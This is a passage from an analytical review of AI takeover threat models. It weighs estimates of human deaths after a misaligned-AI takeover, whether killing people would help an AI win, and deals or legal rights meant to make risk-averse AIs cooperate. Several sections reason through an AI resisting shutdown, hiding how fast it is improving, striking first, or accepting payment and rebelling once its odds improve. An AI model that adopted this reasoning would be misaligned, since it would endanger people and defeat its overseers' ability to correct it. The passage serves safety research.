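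The takeover row assumes that expansion does not cause extinction. The last column adds up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Treating the three routes as independent, to avoid counting the same extinction twice, gives a little under 23%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

For expected deaths, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average in the 75% of cases that don't end in extinction. So the total is

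0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes. It doesn't mean that the AI is likely to kill about half of humanity and stop.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the 85% estimate. One reader of the Redwood Research notes who accepted the basic flow of the argument put the chance that AIs would have even a slight motive to keep people alive at no more than 10–15%. With that figure and the lower failure rate, the same calculation gives roughly a 90% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people. Greenblatt didn't argue for his 85% in any detail, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort".

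### The later, less optimistic estimate

In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt estimated the two possible motives separately. He put about 35% on AIs caring enough for their own reasons to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He put about 75% on outside compensation giving them an incentive to use that much, provided the AIs care about such compensation and nobody offers more for something else. Elsewhere in that discussion, under the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance of slight kindness above 50%, so he was probably still making up his mind.

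If the 35% and the 75% were independent, the chance that at least one of them held would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84%, almost exactly the original figure. The chance that AIs have any motive at all should be somewhat lower, because the 75% has conditions attached and the two aren't independent. Greenblatt agrees that if humans, on reflection, turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, this would be evidence against both.

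His estimates of the harm rose accordingly. He now gave perhaps a 35% chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something about as bad to them. His earlier figure for expansion killing a large fraction of people was 25%. He also gave about a 25% chance of an outcome effectively like extinction. This appears to cover expansion alone, for which he had originally said 15%, rather than all three routes to that outcome. He did not recalculate the total for all three, but if the other two contributed as much as before, it would rise from about a quarter to about a third.

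Some of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If an AI uploads everyone without asking and most are later glad, people can reasonably disagree about whether anyone died.

### Does killing people help an AI win?

An AI's slight concern for humans would protect them least during the takeover, so a lot depends on whether killing people would help the AI then. Greenblatt guesses a 5% chance of extinction from this route, which seems to be the easiest of his figures to dispute.

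He draws a comparison with coups. People who seize a country often kill few of its inhabitants, and he thinks avoiding bloodshed is often their best strategy. Some evidence supports this. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, examined deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and reports that just under half killed anyone.

Several people replied to Greenblatt that coup leaders want a country to rule, and killing its people makes it less valuable. An AI with enough robots wouldn't need subjects, and humans are the only other intelligent party that might stop it. Greenblatt answered that rulers also need few of their citizens in countries where most wealth comes from minerals. But a ruler who lives off oil or diamonds still has to sell them, and other governments can impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that planned to take over the whole world wouldn't need to keep any customers.

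That reply shows that one reason for restraint wouldn't carry over to AI, but there are others. Killing people before the AI is secure could provoke a much stronger response, and an AI that lacked good robots would need people to do physical work. Greenblatt points to *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025, in which AIs gradually build up control while people trust them. Trying to kill everyone early on would only have endangered a plan that was already working, and by the time the AIs could do it safely, it hardly improved their chances.

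De Bruin also finds that coups against military rulers are less bloody than coups against civilian dictators. Military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed and usually fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to resist. People might likewise resist an AI less if they could see that it was going to win and believed it would treat them decently afterwards. If they expected to die, they would have strong reason to fight, and the AI would have more reason to strike first. Coups are a loose analogy for an AI takeover, which has never happened, but the effect of expectations on violence seems more relevant than the average death toll.

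An AI would have the strongest case for killing people if it were only a little more capable than humanity as a whole. People could launch missiles at such an AI, sabotage it or build a rival. Once it had enough robots to keep its own machines running, releasing an engineered virus could make the rest of its plan much simpler. One of Greenblatt's critics found it hard to imagine a takeover without mass killing unless a single AI suddenly became so much more capable than the rest that it could ignore people, and noted that Greenblatt considers this one of the less plausible ways for AI to develop. Greenblatt answers with the gradual takeover in *AI 2027*, but that scenario requires people to keep trusting the AIs for a long time.

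Even if killing people helps an AI, killing *everyone* might not help it much more. Greenblatt asks whether an AI's odds of success would improve if it killed 90% of people rather than 30%. When someone suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war to get humans out of its way, he guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Causing extinction would be much harder. An analysis in Scientific American found that an AI could in principle make Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. But the AI would first need to evade international monitoring, and the analysis concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident and all would be immensely difficult to carry out.

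This supports the gap between Greenblatt's estimates of 25% expected deaths and a 5% chance of extinction during a takeover. It doesn't settle what happens after the AI has won and has far more industry than people have ever had. Heat from its factories could then accidentally warm the planet as much as a deliberate release of greenhouse gases would.

### Holding on to power

Suppose that after the takeover, the AI would give up a share *v* of everything it values to keep humans alive, and there is a probability *p* that the survivors would one day cause it to lose everything. If nothing else matters to the decision, it spares them only if *v* is greater than *p*. An AI with a *v* of a thousandth would have to be more than 99.9% confident that people were harmless, and one with a *v* of a billionth would need the risk to be below one in a billion.

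Those standards are hard to meet. People sometimes escape even from prisons, where guards control nearly everything prisoners can do. Survivors of a takeover might still have computer chips the AI didn't control, find a weakness in its software that its own tests had missed, or know how to build another AI.

Christiano thinks a mature AI civilisation could easily meet the standard. He says even a moderately advanced one could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Another participant in the 2023 discussion suggested giving every human several superintelligent guards, which would take little energy to run compared with keeping the human alive.

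The same plan might be out of reach in the first few months. Language models process text in *tokens*, chunks that are usually a little shorter than a word. A rough calculation supposes that an AI which has just taken over can process 10¹⁶ tokens in six months. There are 8 billion people and about 259,000 minutes in six months, so it has

10¹⁶ / (8 × 10⁹ × 259,000) ≈ 5

tokens for each person in each minute, even if it uses its computers for nothing else. That is only a few words, and people who wanted to hide something could write in code. The AI might manage by watching only the tenth of the population it considered most dangerous, which would give it about 50 tokens a minute for each of them. But it could also decide that killing them was safer.

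So an AI would probably have to give up less to spare people as time goes on. Early on, sparing them might affect its chances of survival, but later it would take only a negligible share of its resources. Christiano's billionth applies to the later stage, and an AI that kills everyone at the beginning does so before sparing them would require so little.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin objected in 2026 that Greenblatt's estimate gives too much probability to intermediate death tolls. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction.

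He doubts that billions of people would passively let an AI's industry kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it was strong enough to win, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Mass death without extinction would require an AI that cared enough about people to disempower them nonlethally, even though that would probably take more resources, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them as a side effect.

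Levin also argues that societies protect people well until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. During a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most of the sick alive, but the death rate can jump more than tenfold if they stop working. An army can hold off a genocidal enemy for years, but massacres follow if it loses. People facing a hostile superintelligence would depend on armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains all at once, and engineered diseases or self-copying robots could take advantage of the first serious breakdown.

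Levin next draws a comparison with airliner accidents. The great majority kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about a third or a half of the passengers. He thinks this is because only a narrow range of speeds and impact angles produces forces that kill about half the people on a plane. Similarly, he expects few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity. An AI that kept growing more powerful would soon be able to kill everyone many times over.

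Levin's remaining worry is that the AI might not be rational enough to compare human lives with galaxies. He says current AIs that defy people have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. A future AI might do something similar on a larger scale. For instance, the results of a physics experiment might upset its basic understanding of the world so badly that it tried to kill everyone, however much this harmed the AI itself. This goes further than Greenblatt's concern that an AI might never get round to saving people.

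These arguments are stronger against a stable world in which an AI has killed half of humanity than against mass death on the way to some other outcome. A plane crash is over in seconds, but a takeover could include a pandemic, a nuclear war or a long conflict between AIs, and each of these might kill some fraction of people without anyone having aimed at that fraction. A war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War did would kill about 300 million today, or nearly 4% of humanity, which Levin would class as an intermediate outcome. His point about failing defences is a reason to think such a disaster might go on to kill more people, but it doesn't show that it usually would.

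Levin's overall forecast has three parts:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny fraction of humans surviving in something like a zoo;
- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% of people but less than 99%;
- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

These three figures cover every way Levin thinks superintelligence might turn out, including those in which people keep control, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, which assumes a takeover. Levin's only figure that assumes a takeover is that about 89% of people would die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

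Levin doesn't show how he got from the first set of figures to the 89%, but it is possible to reproduce it. Suppose that takeovers account for all of the 29% and the 8% and none of the 63%, and that half of humanity dies on average in the 8%. The expected share of deaths given takeover is then (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. On the same assumptions, 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a human zoo. (Greenblatt wouldn't count the zoo as extinction, so part of this difference is a matter of definition.)

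If Levin reasoned this way, the split between few deaths and near-total death mostly reflects whether a takeover happens. The calculation leaves out takeovers in which the AI harms almost nobody, the case that Christiano and Greenblatt take most seriously. Moving 10 of the 63 points into takeovers of that kind would lower Levin's 89% to about 70%.

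## The case that a cautious AI would prefer a deal to a fight

Christiano and Greenblatt mostly asked what an AI would do with people once it had won. But an AI that might lose first has to decide whether to fight at all, and its attitude to risk may matter more to this decision than its final goal. If two AIs wanted only paperclips, one might risk everything for a 50% chance of ruling the universe, while the other might settle for a steady income.

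Anna Salamon gave an early version of this argument in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk at AGI-11. This was a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. She said the work was mostly by her colleague Carl Shulman. Both then worked at MIRI, which released a transcript of the talk in 2014.

Her example is a young AI locked in a box. It thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a guaranteed reward, which her slide showed as a lollipop. Suppose the AI values shutdown at 0 and the universe at 1. It would rather have the universe than the lollipop, but it will cooperate if it values the lollipop at more than 0.8.

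### Goals that a small share would satisfy

To show which AIs might value a small reward so highly, Salamon considers AIs that want up to n copies of a particular genome. Each AI can choose between a guaranteed trillionth of the universe and a 10% chance of all of it.

If n, the number of copies the AI wants, is small, a trillionth of the universe has room for all of them, so the AI has no reason to gamble. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the gamble is worth 100 billion times as much on average as the sure share, so the AI gambles. The AI switches from the deal to the gamble when n reaches ten times the number of copies that fit in the trillionth. A trillionth of the reachable universe is around a billion stars, so any AI that would be completely satisfied with about ten billion stars should take the deal.

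If n is far larger than the universe can hold, the AI can't get anywhere near its limit under ordinary physics. It therefore cares mostly about the small chance that unknown physics, such as a wormhole, would give it vastly more resources. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of making 10²⁰⁰ copies is worth 10¹⁸⁰ copies on average, far more than the AI could make from ordinary matter. So it wants to run physics experiments, and a trillion times the resources would probably not make a discovery a trillion times as likely. On Salamon's numbers, the AI would accept a guaranteed trillionth of the resources rather than fight for everything if owning everything made the discovery less than ten times as likely as owning a trillionth would. The difference might be larger than that if the crucial experiment needed an enormous machine.

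Salamon says there is "some argument" that most AIs one could design would gain much less from each further unit of resources. Shulman is more confident. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, the abstract for the talk, he writes that a wide variety of goals lead to risk aversion in resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. The exceptions could still matter a great deal. One is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which values the last galaxy as much as the first, and MIRI's arguments about tenacity are reasons to expect companies to build something like it.

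The possibility of losing weakens one of those arguments. Yudkowsky suggested that if an AI has a hundred messy preferences, a single one with no stopping point might be enough to make it build a Dyson sphere. That holds if the AI can take the sunlight safely. But suppose that it might lose, that a modest income would fully satisfy ninety-nine of the preferences, and that the open-ended one carries 1% of the weight. If the AI is sure to get that income by cooperating, it gets 99% of everything it could want, so it would attempt a takeover only if it put its chances above 99%. If the open-ended preference carried 60% of the weight, it would attempt a takeover at any chance above 40%.

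People seem to be risk-averse in this way. Salamon says that most people apparently prefer a guaranteed happy life in the United States to a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026), Thornley and MacAskill think this attitude is plausibly a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world. They want companies to deliberately give AIs the same attitude, as a failsafe in case the AIs turn out misaligned.

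### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill use the utility formula from the $40 gamble, in its general form:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α sets how quickly each extra dollar becomes less valuable to the AI. The AI's utility never quite reaches 1, however rich it gets.

Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and a successful one makes it so rich that its utility is practically 1. Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. Rebelling then has an expected utility of p. Let q be its estimate of the chance that people would really pay if it cooperated. Cooperating in return for a promised payment of x has an expected utility of q(1 − e^(−αx)), so the AI cooperates if

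q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p

Dividing by q and solving for x gives

x > −(1/α) ln(1 − p/q)

If α = 0.01, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and there is a 51% chance that people pay, then 1 − p/q is about 0.0196, its natural logarithm is about −3.93, and the AI's price is about $393. Thornley and MacAskill give $394, which is just enough for the AI to prefer the deal. An AI with these preferences would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of ruling the universe.

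A risk-neutral AI with the same chances would want more than half the universe even if it were certain that people would keep the deal. If it thought there was only a 51% chance they would, it would want p/q of the universe, or 98%. The table compares the two kinds of AI at other odds.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds (p) | Chance that people pay (q) | Price for the risk-averse AI | Price for the risk-neutral AI |
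|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | $1.12 | 1.1% of the universe |
| 10% | 90% | $12 | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | No deal | No deal |

Both AIs refuse any deal once rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, so in this model risk aversion only lowers the price. That still matters a lot, because a lower price makes the offer easier to trust. A company could offer an AI $394 and have a long record of paying other AIs similar sums, but nobody could convincingly promise an AI 98% of the universe.

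If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 is worth the same as a wage of about 10¢ a day. An AI company may run many copies of a model, and the copies might not care about one another's income, so Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each one. They also suggest paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, in case the AI is less cautious than it seems.

The plan leaves a lot of room for error about α. An AI with an α of 0.000001 is close to risk-neutral when the stakes are low, so it is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Its price in the main example would be about $3.9 million, or around $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for a superintelligence's labour. But an AI can also be too cautious. Given a choice between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating, it would steal if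 α were above about 0.07.

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks silly, and a clever AI might reason its way out of it. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preference may be strange but is consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI with a series of trades that was bound to leave it poorer. Repetition wouldn't necessarily change its mind either. Many cautious people would refuse one favourable bet but accept a hundred, because the wins and losses tend to average out, and thousands of copies of an AI might reason the same way. But with this formula, the AI's attitude to a bet doesn't depend on how rich it is, and an AI that would refuse each of a set of independent bets would also refuse the whole set. Early experiments are only partly encouraging about whether training can produce such an attitude and make it hold when the stakes are the whole world.

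### When the AI expects to win

If an AI thinks it has a 95% chance of victory and that people are 90% likely to keep their word, it will rebel even if they offer it the universe. Its utility can't rise above 1, so cooperation can never be worth more to it than q, the probability that people keep their word.

Salamon said much the same in 2011. Deals are possible when neither people nor the AI are far stronger than the other. If people are far stronger, they don't have to worry about the AI, and if the AI is far stronger, it has no reason to trade. She presented the idea as an extra safety measure in case an AI turned out to be unsafe, and she didn't want anyone to rely on it.

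Thornley and MacAskill agree that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident to accept a deal. They hope instead for deals with earlier AIs, or with the same AI earlier in its training. Those AIs would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test, or that someone might be watching. People could pay them to reveal any misaligned goals and to help make later AIs safe.

But a cautious AI could take the money for now and rebel once its odds improved. One critic of the proposal thought bold misaligned AIs might be better for humanity, since a bold AI might attempt a takeover while it was still likely to fail, and people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence that an AI had taken a bribe. Thornley answered that even a bold AI would wait until it had some real chance of winning, and that people would be gambling on its failure.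 Delaying a rebellion through a deal is probably worthwhile if people use the time to solve alignment, but much less so if they use it to build the more powerful AI sooner.

Paying for alignment research is difficult because people can't easily tell good work from bad. A misaligned AI might submit a plan that looked sound but led to its victory. Thornley and MacAskill suggest withholding a bonus until people can judge the work. If the odds are the same as before and good work would remove the AI's chance of a successful rebellion, a promise of about $633 in five years would be enough. The AI would then want people to survive those five years, understand what it had done and approve of it. It would also have to believe they would still pay once they no longer needed its help.

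### Whether an AI could trust people to pay

People control nearly all the information an AI sees, so it can't easily check what they tell it. Developers and users also make AIs offers they don't intend to honour. An AI might reasonably wonder whether anyone will remember a promise after society has changed radically. Thornley and MacAskill suggest reserving a channel in which companies never lie to their AIs, setting up a charitable trust to make the payments, and putting the commitments into public records that would be hard to fake.

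These measures would help most with small, frequent payments. They would do less to stop people from deliberately breaking the deal and shutting the AI down, another problem that Salamon raised. An AI that accepts money to reveal its misalignment gives its developer a strong reason to replace it. A company might even keep retraining its models until they stopped accepting deals, which could select for AIs that are better at hiding their goals.

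In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law makes this problem worse by treating an AI as the property of the company that built it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch the AI off or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Its resistance gives people more reason to act quickly, and each side would do better to disable the other first.

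This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Suppose each side gets 3 from peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An attacker therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

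Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would change little, because the AIs already expect people to switch them off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might sell a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would be destroyed and unable to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small contracts, and both sides would lose the profits from all future trade if they fought.

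In the invented example, suppose trade adds 2 to the value of peace for each side. Peace is now worth 5, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to keep it.

The argument also depends on trade staying valuable. If an AI used its profits to become strong enough to win a fight without meaningful losses, and people had little left to sell, the rights would have helped it reach a point where it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it sounds. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that others expect such rights to make deals easier to enforce but doubt that deals require them.

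### Bargaining without caution

Even a risk-neutral AI could have reason to avoid a war, because wars destroy things that both sides want. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model from the study of international conflict. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake. The AI can expect 60% from a war, so it should accept anything better. People can expect 20%, so they should be willing to give up anything less than 80%. Any split that gives the AI between 60% and 80% is therefore better for both sides than a war.

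*Agenda*, a research proposal on trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical negotiation of this kind. An AI tells its developers that it would like to take over the world but has only a 20% chance of succeeding, and suggests they split things 80/20 in humanity's favour. The developers might then reveal defences it hadn't known about. If these cut its chance to 5%, its share would fall too.

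Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) argues for giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly rather than by deceiving people or escaping. Barnett has also argued more generally that AIs with different goals from ours would probably negotiate a settlement. He says rational parties go to war mainly when they misjudge each other's strength, can't commit to an agreement, or are fighting over something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these between humans and AI.

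*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the first two. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and they can't read its plans from its internal workings. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but that might teach people how to defend themselves. The developers in the imagined negotiation face a similar risk if they reveal their defences too early.

Commitment looks like an even harder problem. Suppose an AI accepts a fifth of the world's resources because it has a 20% chance of winning a war. If its chance rises to 60% the next year, it will want to renegotiate. People who see this coming have reason to attack while they are stronger, and the AI has reason to hide how fast it is improving. In the bargaining model, a better outcome than war exists at any given moment, but a lasting peace also needs some way to stop the stronger party from reopening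 the deal. Indivisibility seems the least worrying of the three problems, since land, energy and computers are fairly easy to share.

Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, thinks coexistence is likely even without a formal bargain. He draws on relations between species. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People keep bees for pollination, swim away from jellyfish and ignore most plankton. Greater power might make it easier for an AI to exterminate people, but it would also make it easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so he thinks power alone gives no reason to expect extermination.

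That is a fair point about deliberate extermination, but it is much less reassuring about deaths as a side effect. Brennan-Marquez admits that human indifference has been terrible for many rainforest species. His examples also come from species that still exist, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often a powerful newcomer wipes out other species. And people have never needed the whole ocean for something else, whereas MIRI worries about an AI whose industry would cover the Earth.

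### What a settlement would leave people

A stronger party has no selfish reason to concede more than it would lose in a fight. If an AI could exterminate humanity using a ten-thousandth of its resources, people could get at most that much by bargaining, even if they badly needed more.

Barnett has suggested that people could be well off with a very small share of the available resources. That is plausible once an AI has spread through space, but early on, most of those resources would be on Earth. Eight billion people living as densely as the population of Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, would cover some 4% of the world's land. Agriculture uses 44% of the habitable land, and people could not quickly reduce that by much. An AI that wanted to grow fast might have to give up a lot to leave people enough food, space and clean air, just when its decision whether to spare them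 mattered most.

People could make a war worse for the AI, for instance by threatening to sabotage data centres or even to use nuclear weapons. This might not be enough against an AI that had spread too widely for anyone to switch off. So a settlement might save only a small part of humanity, or save everyone but leave them much poorer. Humanity would survive either way, so the objection is a stronger argument against hurrying to build such AIs than against the prediction that they would settle.

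*Agenda* also considers an AI that is 99.9% sure it could take over but offers a deal anyway. If the AI is risk-neutral and the only downside of fighting is the chance of losing, it should give up no more than a thousandth of what it stands to win. A thousandth of the reachable universe is about 20 million galaxies, so people could do extremely well out of such a deal. But they would have almost no power to enforce it, and if the AI thought there was more than a one in a thousand chance that they would break the deal themselves, it would have no reason to offer one.

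### Caution as a reason to remove people

Caution might also make an AI more dangerous. A risk-averse AI wants above all to avoid terrible outcomes, and people could cause one by shutting it down or building a rival. Critics of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that a strong enough AI would reduce its risks most by taking over decisively, so that nobody could interfere.

Thornley and MacAskill test a version of this objection in an appendix. Their AI wants blue paperclips and wants to avoid red ones. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red, and its utility follows the usual formula with α = 0.01. Below zero, each lost point reduces utility by more than the one before. The AI would turn down a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones.

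Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips, and that a successful takeover would prevent it. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning, rebellion cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10%, while cooperation leaves it at 20%. So it seems a cautious AI should rebel.

But if people pay the AI $394, it can make 394 blue paperclips even during the catastrophe, which on this formula removes 98% of the harm. The chance that people pay is 51%, so the chance of a catastrophe without payment is 20% × 49%, or 9.8%. The chance of a catastrophe with payment is 10.2%, and about 2% of the harm remains in that case. Together these risks are as bad as a 9.998% chance of the full catastrophe, just below the 10% from rebelling, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate. If it thought people were 90% likely to pay, the equivalent figure would be about 2.4%.

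Another appendix covers the unpredictability that people create. If the AI spends its wages on paperclips, even that changes where someone is standing at some moment, and over the years such small changes affect which children are born, what companies they start and how many paperclips the world makes. A takeover would free the AI from these accidents. In an example where a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, the AI's price for accepting a deal rises only from about 392.95 paperclips with no uncertainty to about 393.18 with unlimited uncertainty.

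The increase is so small because a failed rebel is just as exposed to human unpredictability as an AI that cooperates. Rebellion leaves the AI exposed and with nothing 50% of the time, compared with 49% for cooperation. A payment of about 393 paperclips is enough to offset the risk that remains when people do pay. Both appendices therefore arrive at the same comparison between p and q as the original formula.

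The result depends on the payment being useful when things go wrong. One critic imagined an enemy who threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, which would leave the AI with nowhere to make blue ones. Or the future might depend on a single war, making resources worthless unless the AI had enough to win. Thornley agreed that an AI which saw victory as the only way to avoid catastrophe would care only about winning. He thought this unlikely, because even a fairly small chance that resources could soften the catastrophe would make the AI cautious again.

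Thornley and MacAskill give a more disturbing example. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance that people would suffer a far worse fate. A payment would prevent this only if the AI expected to be able to spend the money on helping people in the worst futures. Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

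A deal also leaves the AI in danger from people for as long as they remain in charge. If there were a 1% chance each year that they broke the deal, through malice, carelessness or a change of government, the chance of it lasting a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A critic argued that an AI might eventually prefer to risk a single escape attempt rather than live with this accumulating risk.

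Thornley replied that his example AI hardly looks that far ahead. At any moment it badly wants another $400 or so and cares very little about anything beyond that. If people pay it $10 a day, it will have the $400 in 40 days, and the chance that they break the deal in that time is about 0.1%. A failed escape would put those 40 days of income at much greater risk.

This reply works for an AI that wants a little more of something soon, but less well for one that wants to keep something safe for a very long time, such as a monument or its own existence. If such an AI needed the arrangement to last a century, q would be 37% rather than nearly 100%, and the AI would prefer a 50% chance of a lasting takeover. Even an AI that wants very little could fight for it if it thought people were the main reason it might lose it too soon.

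Risk aversion about resources would protect people even less after a successful takeover. The AI would have far more than it needed, so it would hardly miss the resources needed to feed everyone, but it would still care about any chance that the survivors could one day overthrow it. Its caution would give it no reason to value their survival enough to accept that chance.

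## What can be predicted about an AI whose goals are unknown

Every forecast so far has assumed that the AI is indifferent to people, that it cares about them slightly, or that it wants each extra unit of resources less than the last. Defenders of instrumental convergence say we can predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its goals, because a few things, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any goal. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to find out how much of this claim they can prove.

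### What an indifferent AI would take

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. An agent can act in each region and spend resources from one region in another. It wants the combined final state of all the regions to be as valuable to it as possible.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that all of an agent's best plans take resources from the region where people live if the agent doesn't care what happens there, can get more resources from the region than it spends on taking them, and can use those resources to do better elsewhere.

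In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of zeros and ones, and the agent wants ones. It can burn a digit for energy, which ruins that digit for good, and use the energy to turn a zero into a one somewhere else. If it gives no weight to ones in the human region, it burns every digit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough zeros elsewhere to turn into ones. If it does give them some weight, it still burns some of the region's digits and turns others into ones, whatever arrangement the inhabitants wanted.

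Another theorem shows that an agent that cares a little about the human region still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference that anything in the region could make to the agent. This condition is useful for stating the dispute between Soares and Christiano. Christiano estimated the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. If he is right, the theorem would not apply to an AI that cared about the region by more than that.

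The model's agent always finds the best possible plan, which would take something close to omniscience. The bigger limitation for a forecast is that the theorems assume an agent that is indifferent or nearly so, without showing how likely an AI is to be like that.

### Ignorance as a random draw

Predicting what an AI will do without knowing anything about its goals requires averaging over all the goals it might have. Theorists represent a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and treat the AI's utility function as a random draw.

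The main assumption is *symmetry* between outcomes. Suppose the AI values one of three outcomes at 1, another at 0.5 and the last at 0. Symmetry means that all six ways of matching these values to the outcomes are equally likely. So the AI is no more likely to want an outcome because people like it, or because developers trained the AI to bring it about.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't justify this assumption, because it says nothing about how likely each goal is.

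The answer also depends on how finely one divides up the future. Suppose someone lists ten outcomes, and people survive in nine of them. If the AI can bring about whichever outcome it likes best, and each is equally likely to be its favorite, people have a 90% chance of survival. But if the tenth outcome, extinction, is split into 91 outcomes according to what the AI builds afterwards, people survive in nine of 100 outcomes, and their chance falls to 9%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the AI. MIRI's argument that most possible goals leave no room for humans has the same problem if it relies on counting goals.

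### The theorem about keeping options open

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which studies agents in a *Markov decision process*. In this standard model, an agent moves between a fixed set of states and gets a reward that depends on its current state.

In one of their examples, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or let itself be shut down. It can't come back from any of these. It could stay forever in any of four states: two in the right-hand room, one in the left-hand room, and shutdown. Suppose the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. If the rewards are random and symmetric, each of the four is equally likely to be the best place to stay, so shutdown has a one in four chance. The agent might do better by moving back and forth between two states in a room, which makes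 shutdown even less likely to be the best choice.

The theorem makes this precise without assuming any particular distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that if you reshuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the reshuffled versions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise this to at least three-quarters in the two-room example. The share could be much higher in a larger world. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

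In general, if one move opens up at least as many possibilities as another, most reward functions favour it. "Most" here is a count of reward functions, and it becomes a probability about real AIs only if training is about equally likely to produce any of the versions of a reward function made by reshuffling its rewards among outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and always chooses the actions that earn the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli point out that neither assumption holds for real-world trained systems, and they extend the analysis to other kinds of decision-maker, including some that learn from their surroundings.

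Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner went further and said he thought only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe. But an agent could prefer a room to being shut down without trying to take over the world.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also grants that an AI's desires are random and asks what follows. He assumes that an outsider has no reason to expect the AI to like one possible future more than another, and thinks the AI is as likely to like a given future more than expected as to like it less by the same amount. He also assumes that learning how much the AI likes one future tells the outsider nothing about how much it likes another.

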